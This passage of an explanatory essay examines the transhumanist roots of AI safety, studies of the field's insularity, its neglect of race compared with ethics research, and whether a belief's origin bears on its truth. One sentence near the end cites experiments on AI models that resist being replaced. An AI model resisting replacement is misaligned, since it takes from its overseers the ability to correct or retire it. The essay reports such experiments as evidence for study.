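|---|---|---|
| Hopes for a posthuman future | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares | More, Andreessen |
| Does not share that hope | Joy, Torres | Gebru |

There are people in all four boxes, so neither attitude implies the other. The table does not show how common each combination is, but far more founders of the first organisations belonged in the top left box than in any other.

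### How the ideas spread without the movement

A student who starts work on AI safety today may never have heard of the Extropians. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) helps explain how older ideas reach such a student. It examines how a community of people worried about AI develops and keeps itself going. Its term "epistemic culture" means the shared practices through which a group produces what it accepts as knowledge.

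Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They then analysed four ways the community around them spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on a forum and takes a job at an AI company. By the end, the community has influenced major decisions in the student's private life and career, and it increasingly shapes how the technology industry, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

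This approach doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives, and it can explain why certain assumptions persist after most of the people who first held them have left. But Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community in depth, so their work cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* assumes in its headline that the field is insular, and argues that by working outside universities, researchers lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

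*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It uses keywords to sort papers and authors into safety, which it associates with extreme risks and control, and ethics, which it associates with bias and present harm. The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, far more than expected by chance, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

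However, researchers in both fields collaborate mostly within their own field. Safety researchers worked with one another in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers in 68.2% of theirs. The difference is only about five percentage points, so a transhumanist origin could explain little of it. The conference data also exclude the blogs and forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied, where the safety community may be more closed than its published papers suggest.

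### Race and the scope of "safety"

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro compared research on AI safety and AI ethics, using a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

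Silva and Oduro start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all humanity. They apply this to AI by asking whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. Drawing on Gebru and Torres, they conclude that safety research leaves out racism because of the field's intellectual roots.

Silva and Oduro's counts document the gap well, but they cannot show that transhumanist roots caused it. The language model had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics even if its author called it safety research. The rest of machine learning also paid little attention to race. Of the 254 papers Silva and Oduro found that focused on it, about 114 were among the 67,582 papers from the seven conferences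 not devoted to ethics. At that rate, about four of the 2,182 safety papers would have focused on race. None did, but the sorting rule could explain a shortfall that small.

Only three of the 254 papers described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro also looked at the safety policies of leading AI companies. Most of these policies say when a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks must trigger action, but set no such threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions they found, Nvidia and Cohere, suggest that other companies could set one if they wanted to.

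The answer depends heavily on what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. This would include work on racial bias. They point out that many safety researchers and organisations do not describe their field this way. The narrower usage is a habit that researchers could change without giving up any claim about extinction.

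### Can its origin make the claim false?

Showing where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Chemistry, for example, owes a good deal to alchemists. Beard and Torres accept this point about existential risk, writing that the first wave's commitment to transhumanism and utilitarianism put off outsiders and narrowed the research, while "not necessarily undermining the truth of its claims".

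People also came to worry about AI through routes other than transhumanism. Samuel Butler wrote about the danger in 1863, before the transhumanist movement existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay and treats the danger as part of how people of any politics think about intelligent machines. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career on neural networks and became alarmed by what they could do. In an interview quoted by Silva and Oduro, he ranked the risk that digital intelligence will replace people above bias and discrimination.

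The philosopher John Leslie approached human extinction partly through probability theory. He wrote the most detailed defence of the "doomsday argument", which the physicist Brandon Carter devised. Its premise is that each of us should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half. If the total is 100 trillion, it is one in a thousand. Being this early is therefore 500 times as likely if the total is the smaller one, so according to the argument, people should expect extinction sooner than they otherwise would. Outsiders generally doubt this reasoning, but it involves no hope for a posthuman future.

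Some of these routes were connected. Stuart Russell, for example, raised the question himself but later used the futurists' arguments. Most people who worry about AI today learned words such as "alignment" and "existential risk" from writers whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky had influenced. The older warnings show that someone can arrive at the concern without transhumanism, but not that it would have become a field of research or reached governments without the transhumanists.

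Readers should base their estimate of the danger from AI on evidence about machines, such as experiments on models that resist replacement and Thorstad's objections to the theorems about power, rather than on Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society.

Origins do matter when people have to take a judgement on trust. Toby Ord's figure of a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is a personal estimate, which readers cannot check as they could a proof. If ten forecasters give similar figures after learning the subject from the same books and forums, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately. The history that critics have collected is a good reason to discount such agreement and to give more weight to estimates from people with other backgrounds, whether those estimates are higher or lower.
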